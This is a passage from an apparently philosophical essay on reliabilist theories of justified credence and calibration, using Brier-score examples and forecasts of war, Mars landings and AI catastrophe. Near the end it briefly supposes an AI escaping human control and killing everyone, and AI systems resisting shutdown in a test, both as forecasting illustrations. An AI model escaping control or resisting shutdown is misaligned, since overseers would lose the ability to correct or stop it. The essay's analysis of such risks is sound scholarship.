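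Dunn replies to a similar question that people already care about justification. For example, a juror may want to know whether a witness is justified in being 60% confident that an attacker had brown hair. This shows that the concept of justification is useful, but it doesn't answer Pettigrew, who asks why the juror should care about calibration in particular.

On Pettigrew's own account, a credence is justified if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy, calculated from the objective probability of the statement on the person's evidence. With a proper scoring rule, the credence with the highest expected accuracy equals that probability. Pettigrew therefore approves the same credences as Dunn and Tang, but he can explain their value by their closeness to the truth. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't help anyone find the right credence in a war, because nobody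 knows the objective probability needed to calculate expected accuracy.

#### Which method produced the credence

Reliabilists also have to say which method a person used. Ida's method could be described as believing a human being, a teacher, a biology teacher or someone with a low-pitched voice. Each description covers a different set of cases, and the proportion of true beliefs may differ between sets. This *generality problem* is the reference class problem applied to methods instead of groups of events.

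Tang suggests deciding which cases to count by looking at what happens in Ida's mind. If she would respond in the same way to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, whether in a high voice or a low one, all of those claims count, but her father's claims do not if she would trust him less. Tang admits that this is not a full solution, and it assumes that every belief comes from one definite psychological mechanism.

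Pettigrew identifies a method by the evidence, the statement and the credence it produces. This is more precise, but taken literally, it makes every case of Ida's method concern Darwin's birth in 1809. He was born that year in nearly all similar circumstances, so the frequency is close to 1, and her 0.9 is too low. Tang counts other claims about Darwin to avoid this result.

Someone with a credence of 5% in an AI catastrophe has the same problem. Their 100 earlier forecasts are relevant if their method was "think carefully and name a number", but there may be no earlier cases if it was "weigh arguments about machines that nobody has built". Even the forecaster may not know which description fits.

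#### Average accuracy in similar situations

*The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) uses reliability to judge people's *priors*, the credences they start with before any evidence. Beddor imagines a man, Ira, who is certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira gives a credence of 0 to everything that conflicts with this, so he is coherent. Beddor wants to explain what is wrong with Ira's credence, and with a credence of 0.99 in the same claim.

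Beddor explains this by saying that the credence would be inaccurate in nearly all relevantly similar situations. He measures accuracy as 1 minus the Brier penalty, and reliability as the average accuracy over those situations. If it rains in half of the similar situations, a credence of 0.9 in rain has a reliability of (0.99 + 0.19)/2 = 0.59, and a credence of 0.2 has a reliability of (0.36 + 0.96)/2 = 0.66. The best credence is 0.5, the share of similar situations in which it rains, for the same reason that 0.7 was best for Sally's toadstools.

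Dunn rejected average accuracy as a measure of reliability because it gives better scores on easy subjects. Suppose a blue patch in a tree is a blue jay 95% of the time, and a red patch is a cardinal 70% of the time. Someone who is always 0.7 confident that a red patch is a cardinal has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. Someone who is always 0.6 confident that a blue patch is a blue jay has a lower penalty, 0.17, although 0.6 is far too low.

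Beddor can avoid this result by comparing a credence with the highest reliability the person could achieve on the same topic. The 0.7 is the best possible number for someone who sees only a red patch, while a person who said 0.95 for blue jays would get a penalty of about 0.05. But Tang had already objected to standards that depend on a person's abilities, because people who reason badly and can't do better would then be fully justified. A forecaster who couldn't think clearly about AI could meet such a standard with a foolish number.

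Beddor's account works well for Ira, because the moon is not made of cheese in any situation one could reasonably call similar. It is less helpful for a war. Someone who counts only situations with the same two leaders in power may get a different share from someone who also counts situations with other leaders. Beddor leaves open whether the relevant situations are those close to the actual one or those in which conditions are normal, and nobody can observe either kind.

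Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, tries to make reliabilism usable by someone who doesn't know the objective probabilities. Such a person lists the probabilities they consider possible and chooses the method that does best across the list, for example in the worst case. By the worst-case standard, someone who thinks the chance of a war is between 1% and 20%, and has no data to narrow the range, would say 10.5%, which is never more than 9.5 percentage points away. If the range were 0.1% to 5%, the answer would be about 2.6%. This approach gives definite advice, but as Clifton acknowledges, it justifies the credence only relative to the list.

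### Checks that do not need the final outcome

People can also test a credence in a distant event against their other credences, other people's credences and events that happen sooner.

A forecaster who gives 5% to an AI catastrophe before 2050 and 3% to one before 2100 is incoherent, because a catastrophe before 2050 is also a catastrophe before 2100. Incoherence can be harder to notice in a longer argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe requires three steps, with probabilities of 40%, 25% and 20%, each assuming that the previous steps have happened. The product is 2%, so the forecaster can't coherently give the catastrophe 10%.

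This check only detects inconsistency, and Ira would pass every check of this kind. Beddor shows that incoherent credences are never as reliable as they could be, so at least one of them needs to change. But coherence can't settle which one, because the forecaster could repair the first pair either by lowering 5% to 2% or by raising 3% to 8%.

Another test of consistency is to compare forecasters with each other. If one says 20% and another says 1% on the same evidence, at least one of them has probably weighed it badly, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is reassuring only if they could easily have disagreed. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* warns that any number of experts may share the same cognitive biases. Ten people who learned about AI from the same few essays may give similar numbers because the essays persuaded all of them. If they all overstate the risk by five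 percentage points, their average will also be five points too high.

Events that happen sooner can reveal real errors, because they have outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to people landing on Mars before 2050, and another gives 10%. They agree that an uncrewed cargo ship has a 90% chance of landing there by 2035 if people are going to follow before 2050, and a 30% chance if not. The first forecaster should then give the cargo landing

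0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%,

and the second should give it 36%. If the ship lands, the first has the more accurate credence about the ship. The forecasters should also raise their credences in people landing, to about 82% and 25%. The landing favours the first forecaster's view of Mars, but only modestly, because that view made the landing less than twice as probable. It also favours that view only if the 90% and 30% are about right, which the ship's arrival can't show.

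This check works best when forecasters disagree about the early steps. Two people may make the same predictions every year about how fast AI will improve and how widely companies will adopt it, but one may think there is a 20% chance that it will then escape human control and kill everyone, and the other 1%. Their yearly predictions will get the same scores. To learn anything about their disagreement, they would have to find an earlier event on which they differ, such as whether AI systems will resist being shut down in a particular test.
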